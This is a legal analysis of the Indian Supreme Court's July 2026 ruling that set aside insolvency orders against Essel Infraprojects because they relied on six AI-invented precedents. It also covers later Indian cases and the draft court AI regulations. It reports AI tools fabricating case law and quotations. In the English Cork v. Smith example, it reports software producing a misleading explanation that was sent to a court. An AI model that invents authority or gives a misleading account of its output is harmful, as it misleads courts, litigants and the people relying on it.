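On 2 July 2026, after finding all six citations false, Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court held that a decision supported by invented precedents cannot stand, even if the precedents made no difference to the result. This was stricter than the alternative of disregarding the citations and asking whether Essel's guarantee deed alone supported the insolvency order. The justices sent the bank's application back without deciding whether Essel was still bound by its guarantee.

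### The holdings and the orders

The Supreme Court of India stated the rule in general terms in paragraph 7 of its eleven-page judgment and applied it to the Essel rulings in paragraph 17.

| Paragraph | What the Court held or ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 | An advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct |
| 7 | A judge who relies on false AI-generated material as precedent commits "a serious lapse" |
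| 7 | The resulting decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material had a direct or an indirect bearing on it; "an iota" is enough |
| 9 | The Bar Council of India must set up a committee on advocates who submit such material |
| 17 | A decision based on fake and hallucinated material subverts the rule of law, and a court must set it aside at the earliest opportunity |
| 18 | The NCLT's order and the NCLAT's ruling are set aside, and the bank's application is restored |
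| 19 | The NCLT must decide the application on its merits, on which the Court expresses no opinion |
| 20 | The NCLT should decide preferably within two weeks, and the parties must maintain the status quo until it does |

Under this rule, an advocate is at fault for failing to check, and a judge for relying on something false. On that wording, an advocate who checked properly and was still misled would have a defence. The decision would still be set aside, because that part of the rule does not depend on fault.

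The judges were milder about their own profession in July than they had been in February. In February's Vijayawada case, they had called a decision based on fake judgments misconduct, but in July they used that word only for advocates. TaxGuru reports that the Court called a judge's reliance on such judgments an "equally serious lapse", but the Court's sentence begins "Equally, it is a serious lapse", which does not compare how serious the two faults are.

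The Supreme Court wanted courts to adopt AI as an aid, with "a human in the loop at every stage", and its ruling did not cover "the rightful use of AI". It gave two English examples. Garfield Law, the AI-driven firm, had won a county court judgment for an unpaid fee. In *Cork v. Smith* (2026), a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted an invented quotation from a statute, and the supervising partners missed it. When the High Court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that its software had also produced. The judge publicly admonished the firm but did not start contempt proceedings, because no one had been deliberately dishonest.

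The invented text in *Cork v. Smith* was legislation, whereas paragraph 7 covers only false court precedents. The rule's wording would not cover an Indian order that quoted an invented section of an Act, though its reasoning would still apply.

### How much false material is too much?

Under paragraph 7, a judge must not rely on false material, not even an iota of it may enter the decision-making process, and neither lawyers nor judges may "cite, refer to, or rely on" it. Taken literally, "refer to" would cover a judge who mentions an invented case in order to reject it, and even the Supreme Court's own list of the six invented cases. But the paragraph's last sentence limits the ruling to false material that someone presents or relies on "as if it were a court precedent". The most sensible reading is that the rule applies once a judge treats false material as authority, regardless of how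 much it affected the decision.

*Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Integrity, and The Rule Of Law*, a commentary by the law firm IndiaLaw, paraphrases the rule as covering any judgment "influenced by" fake precedents. The Court's rule is broader, because the Court decided not to require proof of influence.

The Supreme Court also set aside the NCLAT's ruling, although the appellate bench had listed the six citations without relying on them, according to Bar and Bench. This does not show that merely mentioning fabricated precedents is enough to invalidate a ruling, because the NCLAT's ruling would have fallen anyway once the NCLT order it upheld was set aside.

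The Essel case did not require so strict a rule. The NCLT had used a false citation against each of six defences, so an appeal court that asked whether the error mattered would probably also have set the order aside. A later bench could therefore treat the remark about an iota as unnecessary to the decision and therefore not binding. A High Court may be reluctant to do that, because the judges wrote that they were "declaring" the position, and another Supreme Court bench quoted the paragraph in full two months later.

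### Reasons for ignoring the effect on the result

The Court set the rulings aside mainly to protect the integrity of adjudication. It compared false precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands in Bhopal in 1984, because both do their damage before anyone notices. The comparison is extravagant, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because a company that loses control of its business is entitled to reasons, which its lawyers use to decide whether and how to appeal. Essel's lawyers could not argue that their facts differed from those of *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure*, because that case was fabricated. Showing later that the deed led to the same result would not have given Essel the reasoned decision it should have had in 2024.

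It is also hard to prove what influenced a judge. A written order contains the reasons the bench chose to record, which may not be the ones that persuaded it. The NCLT's finding on the demerger, for example, rested on both the guarantee deed and the invented ICICI decision. Judges do not normally give evidence about their deliberations, so Essel could never have proved that the false case changed the finding.

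This is a good argument against making the appellant prove influence, but a weaker one for dropping the question altogether. An appeal court can ask whether the genuine reasons lead to the same result without knowing what was in the judge's mind, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did when it upheld the Vijayawada order.

The third argument is deterrence. A judge or official who knows that one false citation will undo months of work has a strong reason to look up every case. By early 2026 the French researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 1,247 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. The rate had risen from about two a week before spring 2025 to two or three a day by the end of that year. Closer checking may explain part of the increase, but warnings had not solved the problem.

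But setting an order aside usually hurts someone other than the person who relied on the invented cases. In the Essel case, the bank lost an order in its favour because of citations that it says its lawyers never put forward. The tribunal members lost nothing, except perhaps some reputation. The threat of being set aside works better against government departments, which lose their own penalty or tax demand when one of their officers cites an invented case.

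### The objections

Indian appeal courts usually ask whether an error affected the result. Under section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure, they may not reverse a decree because of a defect in the proceedings that affected neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. In *Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan* (1954), the Supreme Court said the policy behind this and similar provisions is that a judgment reached after a trial on the merits should not be reversed on a technical ground unless there has been a failure of justice.

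The Code of Civil Procedure does not bind the NCLT, and a false precedent is arguably worse than a technical defect because it is part of the reasoning. But appeal courts also uphold decisions that reached the right result for a wrong legal reason. A judge who honestly misunderstands the leading case on guarantees may harm a party more than one who adds an invented case to a sound argument, yet only the second judge's order is automatically set aside. The Supreme Court did not discuss the usual approach or explain why it should not apply.

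A second objection is delay, particularly in insolvency, where a company's assets can lose value while its creditors wait. The remand added fairly little delay here. The NCLT took seven and a half weeks instead of the suggested two, in a dispute over a loan that had fallen due in December 2018, and most of the delay came from the earlier proceedings and appeals. But a new order gives the losing side a new right of appeal, and a remand would be far more disruptive in a case where witnesses had to testify again or creditors had already approved a rescue plan. The Supreme Court might have avoided the remand by interpreting the deed and the demerger scheme itself, since both sides had argued the merits before it.

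The rule also gives losing parties a reason to search orders for a single bad citation. Checking costs almost nothing compared with a claim as large as the bank's, and software can make it cheaper still. Before July, such an argument had already helped the airline that accused a Delhi judge of using AI. The Delhi High Court suspended the award against the airline in return for a deposit of less than a fifth of the sum, without first deciding whether the allegation was true.

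Some of this searching is useful, as it was in Essel's case. But the reward is the same whether the false case settled the dispute or was only cited for a point nobody contested. A party that notices a false citation early may even do better to argue the merits first and reveal the citation only if it loses. Nothing suggests that Essel did this, but the rule does not discourage it.

A presumption that a false precedent affected the outcome would meet most of these objections. The party defending the order would have to show on appeal that the genuine reasons led to the same result. In this case, Jammu and Kashmir Bank would have had to defend the NCLT's answers to all six defences without the invented authorities. But appeal courts would have to examine the merits each time, and the Court had some reason to prefer a simple rule while false citations were multiplying.

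On balance, the Court was right to set aside the Essel order, because the tribunal used false authority to support its findings on the main disputed points. The Court's reasons would not justify setting aside a long and otherwise careful judgment over one false citation on an uncontested point.

### Later decisions

Later decisions have tested the rule less than you would expect from how many there are, because the side that had won seldom defended the order. Thyagarajan's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* describes a ruling of 20 August 2026 about a state tax officer in Surat. The officer, who was still on probation, admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments, and apologised unconditionally. The High Court quashed the order and the appellate proceedings that followed, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case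 Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

The Supreme Court first applied paragraph 7 to another case on 2 September, when it set aside a Surat customs officer's penalty on a diamond importer, along with the High Court ruling that had upheld it. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India*, wrote that the Court did not need to consider the merits because the officer's reliance on "dubious" material invalidated the penalty. This extended the rule from courts and tribunals to a government officer who decides disputes. The bench also went further than the Essel judges by requiring a different officer to decide the matter again. Because the government did not contest the point, the judges did not have to consider whether the penalty could have been upheld without the false cases.

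The Bombay High Court quashed a third order by consent. The customs commissioner had ruled against Quanta Logistics on 11 August 2026, less than six weeks after the Essel judgment, and had cited two Supreme Court decisions that appeared in no database. When the company asked for copies, the department failed to provide them. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that Quanta relied on the *Gadiya* ruling and that the department agreed to reconsider. The timing slightly weakens the deterrence argument, although the commissioner may not have heard of the new rule.

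Courts can avoid relying on a false precedent if they spot it before they rule. In November 2026 the Madhya Pradesh government cited a nonexistent Supreme Court judgment to defend bypassing a departmental inquiry. The reference it gave belonged to the Manu Sharma case, which was about suspending a criminal sentence, according to Hindustan Times' *MP High Court pulls up state government for using AI* (2026). The High Court criticised the government, held that it could not skip the inquiry, and allowed it to start a new one.

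The clearest limit so far comes from the Allahabad High Court, in litigation over the Krishna Janmabhoomi site in Mathura. Someone had cited fabricated Supreme Court judgments to the court before it made an earlier order. Upadhyay (2026), in *Citing Fabricated Judgments May Be Professional Misconduct*, reports that the court refused to treat the order as invalid. The court had based the order on the Code of Civil Procedure's rules for suits involving minors and people of unsound mind, and the fabricated judgments had played no part in it.

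This fits paragraph 7 if the rule depends on a judge treating false material as authority. It is harder to reconcile with the "iota" sentence, because false judgments were among the arguments before the court when it decided. The Allahabad reading is better, because otherwise a party could submit an invented case, lose, and then use its own false citation to attack the result.

### Does the rule cover an honest human mistake?

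If a judge who has never used a chatbot miscopies a word from *Canara Bank*, or types "(2018) 16 SCC 282" instead of "228", an Indian court would probably treat the honest slip as an ordinary error, to be corrected on appeal if it mattered. The rule in paragraph 7 concerns "fake or hallucinated" material, and a miscopied quotation from a real judgment is neither. In paragraph 15 the Court did list a "wrong citation of an existing reported judgment" among the faults in the NCLT's order, but the passage attached to that citation was also invented.

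Copying errors are harder to distinguish from fabrications in practice because the Essel judges did not require proof that anyone had used AI. A judge who innocently quoted a poor digest could produce a passage very like the one attributed to *Everest Kento*. One workable test is whether the words can be traced to a source. A copying error leaves most of the original in place, so a reader can find the source and see what went wrong, whereas an invented paragraph has no source.

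*Gadiya* blurs the line further, because Datta's bench counted as apparent hallucinations both cases that did not exist and real cases that did not support the officer's propositions. Lawyers and judges misread precedents all the time, and appellants often complain that the court below did so. If every misreading could count as a hallucination, an appellant could have an order set aside without showing that the error mattered. The customs order also cited non-existent cases, so the bench did not have to decide whether misdescribed cases alone would have been enough to set the order aside. A later court should hold that they are not, unless the order attributes invented words to the case.

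The word "fake" is wide enough to cover a precedent that a person deliberately made up, even though some of the surrounding phrases refer to AI. A losing party suffers the same harm whoever invented the case, and it would be strange for an order to survive because a human forged its authority. A test based on whether the decision and the quoted words exist would be fairer than one based on how they were produced, and much easier to apply.

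### Is "no decision" the same as void?

SCC Times, a legal news site from the publisher of the SCC law reports, described decisions based on false precedents as "void in law". Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, also used "void" in the headline on the day of the ruling. The Court wrote that such a decision is "no decision" and that it "has to be set aside", but did not call it void. The first phrase suggests that the decision never had legal effect, while the second suggests that it stands until a court sets it aside.

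In Indian law, a void order has no legal effect from the start, while a voidable one has full effect until a court sets it aside. Under *Kiran Singh*, a decree from a court without jurisdiction is void, and a party can raise this whenever someone tries to enforce it, even in separate proceedings. A decree against someone who has died is also void, and LawChakra's *Judges Citing Fake AI-Generated Judgments Is Not Just an Error* mentions one from Ghaziabad that the Allahabad High Court held void on that ground. The NCLT's order was different because the tribunal had jurisdiction over Essel and heard both sides, and bad reasoning does not normally take away a court's jurisdiction.

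Even a void order operates in practice until a court declares it invalid. The Supreme Court held this in *State of Punjab v. Gurdev Singh* (1991), where dismissed government employees argued that they could sue at any time because their dismissals were void. The Court ruled that they had to sue within the limitation period.

The Essel orders fit the voidable category better. The judges set both rulings aside, restored the application and told the parties to keep things as they were. These steps would have been largely unnecessary if the rulings had never had any effect. If the question comes up directly, an Indian court will probably (perhaps an 80% chance) hold that "no decision" means a decision that an appeal court must set aside once someone properly challenges it. The main reason for doubt is the Court's own strong language.

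Whether the order was void or voidable affects the validity of what people did under it. Almost thirteen months passed between the admission of the bank's application and the Supreme Court's first status quo order. An insolvency professional who takes over a company in that time may sign contracts, pay suppliers, collect claims and charge fees. If the order was void, the professional never had authority to do any of this and every transaction is open to attack, whereas if it was voidable, those acts generally stand unless a court reverses them. The Supreme Court gave no directions on how to treat such acts. It also did not say who should run Essel in the meantime, although setting aside an admission order would ordinarily return control to the directors.

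Courts can undo payments when they have good reason to. RawLaw's *Allahabad High Court recalls interest order obtained through fraud* describes a case in which landowners used a copy of a compensation award that had been altered to add interest of 9% and 15%. The Bareilly Development Authority paid under pressure of contempt proceedings before it detected the alteration. The High Court then recalled its order and ordered the money recovered. That remedy was aimed at people who had gained from a fraud on the court. A supplier who dealt honestly with Essel's insolvency professional would be in a much stronger position, and so would the bank, since nobody has shown that it knew the citations were false.

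Treating "no decision" as void would be even worse for orders that nobody appealed. If a false citation made an order void, a company's former owners could try to reopen the case years after the deadline for an appeal, when a liquidator might already have sold the company's factory to a buyer who knew nothing of the citation. The Essel order and the customs penalty were both under appeal when the Supreme Court set them aside, so neither ruling decides what happens to a closed case. A party that discovers a false precedent too late to appeal would probably have to ask the tribunal to recall its order, and would have to explain why it had not checked the case sooner.

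## Did the false precedents change the outcome?

The false precedents probably did not change the outcome. On 24 August 2026, 53 days after the Supreme Court's judgment, a new bench admitted the bank's application again without using any of the six false citations. It rejected every defence, relying mostly on the text of Essel's guarantee. But the new bench knew how the case had ended the first time, and its reasoning on the demerger, the main point in dispute, has gaps.

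### The second order

Vinay Goel, the judicial member, and Charanjeet Singh Gulati, the technical member, heard the case in Court V of the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) in Mumbai, where the 2024 bench had also sat. Their 20-page order records that the Supreme Court had set aside both earlier rulings and sent the matter back, but it does not explain why or mention the false precedents. Insolvency Tracker's detailed news report on the order, *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects*, does not mention them either. The bench's omission is defensible because the Supreme Court had asked it to decide the merits afresh, but someone who read only this order would not learn what was wrong with the previous one.

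The bench considered only whether Essel was liable under the deed of guarantee. In its findings it discussed three precedents, all cited by Essel in its written submissions. A reader can therefore see where each case came from, which was impossible in 2024. The bank had also cited a Supreme Court decision, *Himachal Pradesh Financial Corporation v. Pawna*, but the bench did not use it. The order gives the decision's reference as "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7", presumably a misprint for page 617.

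| Essel's defence | False precedent in 2024 | Other reason in 2024 | Reason in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 renewal letter did not mention its guarantee | *State Bank v. Shree Ram* | The letter left existing terms unchanged | The same, and no document released Essel or replaced its guarantee |
| The bank asked Pan India Infraprojects for a guarantee | *Everest Kento* | The bank wanted equivalent security after the land moved | Clause 9 makes Essel's guarantee additional to other security |
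| The demerger moved the guarantee | *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure* | The deed was independent of the Gorai project | The scheme moved only the project's liabilities and did not name the guarantee; clauses 2, 8, 9 and 11 kept it alive |
| The application gave no date of default | *V.S. Dempo* | Default occurred when the bank called on the guarantee | The same, and a missing date matters only if the claim is out of time |
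| The bank was already pursuing two other companies | *Canara Bank* | A secured creditor can pursue several companies tied to the asset | A creditor can pursue the borrower and guarantors together until someone pays |
| The bank's officer lacked authority | *Sarbjit Singh* | The officer's broad powers were "likely to include" it | Clauses 2(a) and 2(d) of the power of attorney allow proceedings to recover debts |

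In its 2024 order, the National Company Law Tribunal quoted the guarantee deed's opening recital and two clauses, one on defective securities and one on payment on demand, but none of the four clauses that the 2026 bench relied on most. Clause 2 bars Essel from doing anything that would relieve it of the guarantee, and clause 11 keeps the guarantee binding on Essel until the loan is cleared. These terms are a stronger response to Essel's defences than the invented passages were.

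Without *Canara Bank*, the 2024 bench had little support on parallel proceedings, because it relied on the bank's rights over land that Essel no longer owned. The 2026 bench called it "well settled" that a lender can pursue everyone liable at once, and noted that the bank had recovered nothing from the other two companies. It cited no case for the rule, but elsewhere it relied on section 128 of the Indian Contract Act, 1872, under which a guarantor owes whatever the borrower owes unless the contract provides otherwise. The rule also had a genuine precedent in *BRS Ventures Investments v. SREI Infrastructure Finance*, where the Supreme Court held in July 2024, about five weeks before the first Essel order, that a lender can bring insolvency applications against a borrower and its corporate guarantor at the same time.

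The officer's power of attorney dates from October 2015, before Parliament passed the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code in 2016, so it could not have named the Code. Unlike the first bench, the second identified the clauses that gave the officer his powers, but it still had to assume that a power to recover debts includes a power to open insolvency proceedings. Essel could reply that insolvency is a process for all creditors, not a way for one of them to collect a debt. Neither bench discussed *Palogix*, the appellate ruling that Essel had cited on this point in 2024.

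The finding on the date of default depends on the bank's demand to Essel for Rs 78.19 crore, dated 29 October 2019. Essel objected that the bank had not proved delivery. The bench did not apply clause 6, which treats a registered letter as received six days after posting if the bank proves that it was properly addressed and sent. Instead, the bench reasoned that Essel had never denied receiving the demand. That is true as far as the order shows, although Essel had already complained in 2024 that there was no evidence of a valid notice.

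The bench also held that the claim was in time, without showing the calculation. That conclusion seems right, although the dates in the order put the bank's application more than four years after the default and the limit is three years. The filing date given, 13 November 2023, is after the tribunal had revived an earlier application, and the Supreme Court's pandemic orders excluded the period from March 2020 to February 2022 from such limits.

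### Whether the 2017 renewal released Essel

In 2024, Essel argued that the renewal letter's silence implied a release. By 2026 it had turned this into an argument under two sections of the Contract Act. Under section 62, parties who agree to replace a contract with a new one (novation) no longer have to perform the old one. Section 133 frees a surety from liability for transactions that take place after the lender and borrower change their contract without the surety's consent.

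All three of the Supreme Court decisions Essel cited are real:

- ***Lata Construction v. Rameshchandra Ramniklal Shah*, (2000) 1 SCC 586**, arose from a builder's failure to deliver a flat. The tribunal cited it for the rule that novation requires a complete substitution, so that the old and new contracts cannot stand together.
- ***Chrisomar Corporation v. MJR Steels*, (2018) 16 SCC 117**, was about fuel supplied to a ship, and is in the same volume as the real *Canara Bank* decision. The tribunal cited it for the rule that an alteration ends the original contract only if it goes to the root of that contract.
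- ***Bhagyalaxmi Co-operative Bank v. Babaldas Amtharam Patel*, 2026 SCC OnLine SC 326**, was only months old. The tribunal cited it for the rule that a surety is discharged only by a material change. The court record, Supreme Court of India's *Bhagyalaxmi Co-operative Bank Ltd. Versus Babaldas Amtharam Patel* (2026), confirms that Justices B.V. Nagarathna and Ujjal Bhuyan heard the appeal and that it was listed for judgment on 27 February 2026.

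The bench decided all three points against Essel. It found that a second guarantee from Pan India Infraprojects could exist alongside the first, so it had not replaced the first. The renewal letter had not changed what the borrower had to repay, so there was no material variance.

The bench did misstate the test in *Chrisomar*. It said an alteration must change the original contract so much that the modified contract "has no independent meaning or content apart from the original". This is backwards, because a modified contract with no independent meaning leaves the original in force. The bench then applied the test correctly, so the error did Essel no harm. Appeal courts have always dealt with ordinary mistakes like this about real cases, and anyone can find this one by reading the judgment.

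Section 133 would have been of limited use to Essel even if the renewal had been a material change. The section covers only transactions after the change, and the bank paid out the loan in December 2013, almost four years before the renewal. However, the loan was an overdraft, which a borrower can repay and draw again, so Essel could argue that it was not liable for any of the unpaid money that Pan India Utilities drew after November 2017. The bench found that Essel had proved no such transaction, and the order contains no analysis of the account. The bench also did not consider whether the reduced credit limit was a variance, though a lower limit would normally help a guarantor.

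### The weaker points in the reasoning

The bench relied repeatedly on clause 8, which covers absorption and amalgamation, but neither had happened to Essel. Only its subsidiary had merged with another company. The bench even used the clause against the argument about the renewal letter, which had nothing to do with a merger.

Clause 9 is also narrower than the bench suggested. It makes the guarantee additional to any other security "offered by us", which in a deed signed by Essel most naturally means security from Essel. The bench left out those three words when it held that the clause expressly allowed a guarantee from Pan India Infraprojects. It did not really need clause 9 to allow that guarantee, because a lender can ordinarily ask for a second guarantee without giving up the first. The bench later wrote that the deed also preserved Essel's liability if the bank accepted "substituted"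 security, but none of the clauses it quoted mentions substitution.

The most serious gap concerns the demerger. The bench mistook paragraphs of the High Court's order approving the scheme for clauses of the scheme itself. In those paragraphs, the companies answered a government official's objections. Another Mumbai bench had quoted the actual clauses seven months earlier, in the liquidation of Pan India Infraprojects. According to the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu & Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Mr. Ajay Agrawal* (2026), the scheme transferred the Gorai project's liabilities, including contingent ones, "as may be determined by the Board" of Essel. It also transferred any other liability that the board deemed to belong to the project. Under clause 3.1, deeds relating to the project became enforceable against the subsidiary in Essel's place, even if the deeds provided otherwise.

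If the guarantee belonged to the Gorai project, clause 3.1 would therefore override clause 8 and probably clauses 2 and 11. The August bench answered mainly that the scheme did not specifically identify the guarantee. That answer is incomplete, because the scheme left it partly to Essel's board to identify liabilities. The January bench had seen no board resolution about the guarantee, but it inferred from Essel's defence in the 2024 case that the board had decided to transfer it.

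That inference is generous to Essel, since a company's position in a lawsuit is poor evidence of what its board decided a decade earlier. The guarantee also had no obvious connection with the Gorai project, because it supported another company's borrowing. A court would be reluctant to accept that Essel's directors could move it to a subsidiary without the bank's agreement. An appeal on this point would probably fail (perhaps an 80% likelihood), but the August order doesn't fully answer it.

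The bench was less convincing on Essel's complaint that the bank had argued the opposite in the liquidation. Indian courts do not let a litigant "approbate and reprobate", or take a position for one purpose and deny it for another. The August bench found no contradiction because, in its account, the bank had treated Pan India Infraprojects only as an additional guarantor under the 2017 letter and a 2018 declaration. But according to the January order, the bank argued that the two court-approved schemes had put Pan India Infraprojects in Essel's place under Essel's own guarantee.

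The January bench did not allow this. It upheld the bank's mortgage over the land, but ruled that the bank, having chosen to pursue Essel on the guarantee, could not also claim that the guarantee had moved. In support, it quoted the 2024 order's finding that the guarantee had survived the restructuring, which the 2024 bench had based partly on the invented ICICI decision. The bank then told the August bench that the January ruling had already settled the demerger point in its favour. The finding had thus come back through another bench's order after the Supreme Court had set the original aside. The August bench recorded the bank's argument but did not adopt it.

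### Would the 2024 bench have reached the same result?

The second order proves that a tribunal could reject all six defences without false authority. The appellate tribunal had also upheld Essel's liability in 2025, based on the deed and the correspondence. But each bench knew the earlier result and worked from much the same documents, so these rulings are not independent repetitions of the first decision. The 2026 bench also had better arguments from both sides. The benches' agreement is evidence of the strength of the bank's case, but much weaker evidence of how the 2024 bench reached its decision.

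The 2024 order suggests that the bench had reasons that did not depend on the precedents. The bench used the bank's argument to answer the point about the renewal letter before citing any case, and it quoted the deed before turning to the ICICI decision. The drafter might have reached a conclusion first and added the precedents afterwards for support.

Other parts of the order suggest that the tribunal used the false cases in place of its own analysis. Essel had argued that the scheme overrode clause 8, but the bench discussed neither the clause nor the wording of the scheme. If its members believed that the Supreme Court had already decided what happens to a guarantee in a restructuring, they had little reason to read either closely.

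The same bench would probably (about 90% likely) still have admitted the application without the false citations. Most of the doubt comes from the demerger, where a closer reading of the scheme could have raised a harder question. The false precedents more likely changed the reasons Essel received than the result.

### The time lost and the new insolvency process

The two admission orders are 726 days apart, almost two years. Pooja Ramesh Singh's appeals, which were not originally about the false precedents, took up most of that time. If the Supreme Court of India had upheld the admission on the merits in July 2026, the insolvency process could have resumed then. The remand itself delayed the bank by 53 days and left work to be repeated.

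By 18 September 2025 the insolvency professional had received 50 claims totalling Rs 13,542 crore (135.4 billion rupees) and had admitted 40 of them, worth Rs 10,779 crore, according to IBBI's *List of Creditors* (2025). Four days later an interim order of the Supreme Court of India froze the process. It applied for a little over nine months, until the judgment of 2 July 2026, in which the Court told the parties to keep matters as they stood until the NCLT ruled again. The bank's Rs 87.43 crore was less than 1% of the total claimed, so the delay mostly affected creditors who had no part in this dispute.

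The directors' position is less clear. Their powers were suspended for 22 months under an order that the Supreme Court then treated as "no decision". They may not have regained full control in July, since a lawyer for the interim resolution professional appeared at the August hearing, before the new order had appointed anyone to that post. On the other hand, the long freeze may have helped Essel, since a company can benefit from one when it is trying to avoid a sale or liquidation.

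The 2026 bench appointed Hemant J. Mehta, the same professional as in 2024, and told the bank to deposit Rs 5 lakh towards the initial costs, up from Rs 2 lakh. Three days later Mehta invited creditors to submit claims by 7 September 2026. The notice, IBBI's *Public Announcement* (2026), gives the estimated end of the process as 20 February 2027, 180 days after the order.

Essel's side had 30 days to appeal to the NCLAT, which could allow 15 more for good cause, so the time ran out in early October 2026. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal, but one may have been filed, since many insolvency appeals go unreported and Singh had challenged both earlier admissions. Even a successful appeal might not keep Essel out of insolvency for long, because other lenders have pursued the company and IBBI lists a separate application against it that the NCLT revived in October 2023.

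## Who is being held to account, and what checks are being introduced?

As far as the public record shows, nobody has been penalised for the six false citations in the Essel order. In paragraph 9 of its July 2026 judgment, the Supreme Court of India directed the Bar Council of India (BCI), the statutory regulator of advocates, to form a committee on lawyers who put AI-generated precedents before courts. It gave no comparable direction about tribunal members, although the evidence in this case suggested that the false citations came from the tribunal's own research.

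The likely reply is that rules for courts were already being drafted, which paragraph 5 of the judgment partly supports. The Court had published draft regulations on AI a month earlier. Justice Narasimha, one of the two judges in the Essel appeal, heads the committee that prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The judges may not have wanted to pre-empt a consultation that one of them was leading.

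That reply is only partly convincing. The draft was still open for public comment on the day of the judgment, so it bound nobody. It covers tribunals but sets no penalty for a member who relies on an invented case. The Court could also have asked the NCLT's president to issue interim instructions to members as easily as it asked the BCI for a committee.

### The Bar Council and its committee

The Court wanted the BCI to frame guiding principles and prescribe disciplinary action for lawyers who present false material as precedent, according to Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*. The same two judges had asked orally for an expert panel in May, and this time they put the request in a judgment.

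The BCI had already told Parliament much of what such principles would contain. Choudhury reported on 4 June 2026, in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?*, that the council had answered a parliamentary query about AI in the legal profession. The council said advocates answer for everything they file, whatever software helped to prepare it. "The machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court," the council wrote.

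The council allows lawyers to use AI for preliminary research, drafting help, summaries, indexing and transcription. But they must check every statute, precedent, quotation and proposition of law it produces against an authoritative source. Checking quotations is important because that is the only check the citations of *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* would have failed.

The Advocates Act, 1961 already allows the disciplinary committee of a state bar council to reprimand advocates, suspend them from practice or remove their names from the roll. Advocates can appeal to the BCI and then to the Supreme Court. Since the Essel judgment has already declared unverified citation to be misconduct, the committee would mainly contribute a scale of penalties and a clearer idea of how much checking is enough. Courts can act in the meantime. Tijoriwala reports in *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire*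 that the Bombay High Court has ordered costs over fabricated citations.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. Six days after the judgment, LiveLaw's *Following Supreme Court Verdict, BCI To Audit State Bar Councils' Disciplinary Mechanisms* (2026) reported that the BCI planned to meet the following week and set up expert committees to carry out Supreme Court directions, including an audit of how state bar councils handle discipline and a plan for a national legal academy. Neither task resembles the one in paragraph 9, so the BCI may have been responding to a different ruling. By early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a committee on false precedents, or any principles or penalties from one, though the BCI could have formed one without publicity.

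Stricter rules for advocates would probably not have prevented the errors of August 2024. They could have done so only if the false passages came from the bank's written material, which is possible but unlikely. The rules might have helped someone find the errors sooner, since lawyers who have to verify their own citations may also start checking those in an order they are appealing.

### Who can discipline a member of the NCLT?

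The central government can remove an NCLT member, but the procedure is much better suited to corruption or incapacity than to a careless order. Section 417 of the Companies Act, 2013 allows removal for proved misbehaviour or incapacity after an inquiry by a Supreme Court judge nominated by the Chief Justice of India. The government can suspend the member during the inquiry if the Chief Justice agrees.

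The Tribunals Reforms Act, 2021 introduced a different procedure for removing members, in which the government acts on the recommendation of the committee that selects them. The Chief Justice or another Supreme Court judge chairs that committee. The grounds for removal are insolvency, conviction for an offence involving moral turpitude, incapacity, a conflicting financial or other interest, and abuse of position serious enough that keeping the member in office would harm the public interest. In November 2025 the Supreme Court struck down central parts of the Act on appointments and tenure, so the procedure for any particular member is somewhat uncertain.

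Relying on an invented precedent fits none of these grounds well. A tribunal member who trusted a chatbot or an assistant's research note has been careless, but has not obviously abused the position. Removal would also be a harsh penalty for a single order. Letting the government easily remove members over their reasoning would threaten their independence, particularly since the government is often a party before tribunals.

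Tribunal members face few sanctions short of removal. The NCLT's president can transfer cases between benches and withdraw work from a member, but the statutes have no equivalent of the reprimand or fixed suspension that an advocate can receive. Members also serve fixed terms, so if an inquiry began only after an appeal had ended, the member concerned might already have left.

Article 235 of the Constitution gives each High Court control over the district court judges in its state, including their discipline. The Andhra Pradesh High Court could therefore ask the Vijayawada trial judge for a report and decide whether to accept the explanation. High Courts can also review the NCLT's orders and supervise its proceedings, but they do not control its members' careers.

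In February 2026, the judges who later decided the Essel appeal proposed to examine "the consequences and accountability" of the Vijayawada trial court's reliance on false judgments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Flags Trial Court’s Reliance on AI-Generated ‘Fake’ Judgments*. Their Essel judgment five months later set no consequences for a judge who relies on such judgments.

A fair process would have to start by finding out who added the six passages and how. The Supreme Court could have asked the 2024 bench for a report without accusing anyone, and the people now writing AI rules would then know what they need to prevent.

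The threat of discipline for citing fake cases would probably not have prevented the errors on its own, because whoever added the citations most likely believed they were real. A known penalty for failing to check citations would have a better chance, because people decide whether to check.

### Whom the draft AI regulations would bind

The draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026 would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, the lower courts, and tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes, so they would cover both the NCLT and the NCLAT. The Supreme Court published the draft on 3 June 2026 and asked for public comments by 20 June. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), issued on 16 June, moved the deadline to 15 July.

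The draft also covers the kind of use that probably occurred in the Essel case. It defines court work to include legal research and drafting, and an AI tool as any software that uses AI for a task connected with that work. A tribunal member or assistant who asked a public chatbot for precedents would be using such a tool, even if the tribunal had never bought or installed one. The draft's definition of hallucination explicitly includes invented or misstated precedents.

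The Supreme Court's AI committee would act as the committee for the NCLT and the NCLAT, but the Chief Justice of each High Court would decide when the regulations take effect for the courts and tribunals within that High Court's jurisdiction. The NCLT has benches across the country, so the rules could begin on one date in Mumbai, where the NCLT decided the Essel case, and on another in New Delhi, where the NCLAT heard the appeal. A single date for national tribunals would be simpler.

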